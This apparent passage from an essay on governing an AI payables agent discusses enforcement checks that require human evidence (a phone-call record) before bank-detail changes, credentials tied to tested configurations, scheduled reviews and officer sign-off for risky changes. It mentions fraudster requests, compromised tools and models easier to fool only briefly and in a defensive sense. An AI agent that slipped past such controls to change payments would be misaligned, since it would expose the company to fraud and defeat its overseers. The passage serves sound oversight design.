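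But a fresh check isn't enough if it confirms only that the agent has permission. The payables agent is allowed to change bank details, so a fraudster's request would pass unless the check also required the clerk's record of a phone call. That requirement still applies even if an attacker has compromised tool F or a new model is easier to fool.

Enforcement has drawbacks. If the central decision point fails, the agent should stop, which will delay invoices. The rules may also block legitimate work, and they cover only the outcomes that someone thought to forbid. They don't test whether a new model still reads invoices correctly, so the company still needs acceptance tests for that and for the enforcement itself.

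The manufacturer could link the two by giving the agent credentials that work only with the accepted configuration and expire after a fixed period. If a tool or its description changed, the payment system would refuse the agent until it passed the required tests. The World Economic Forum similarly wants its profile to become a file that software can read and enforce. Automatic checks wouldn't catch every change, because the manufacturer usually can't inspect a model or tool that runs on someone else's computers. A scheduled review, perhaps every six months, would give it another chance to find what they missed.

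The chief operating officer shouldn't have to approve all 30 changes personally, since officers can tire of approvals too. The program could renew the acceptance when a change passes every required test and makes no new outcome reachable. The officer would decide the remaining cases, such as a new payment tool, a failed trial or a request to weaken a control. The officer would also sign for the rules the program uses to determine which changes need the officer's decision.
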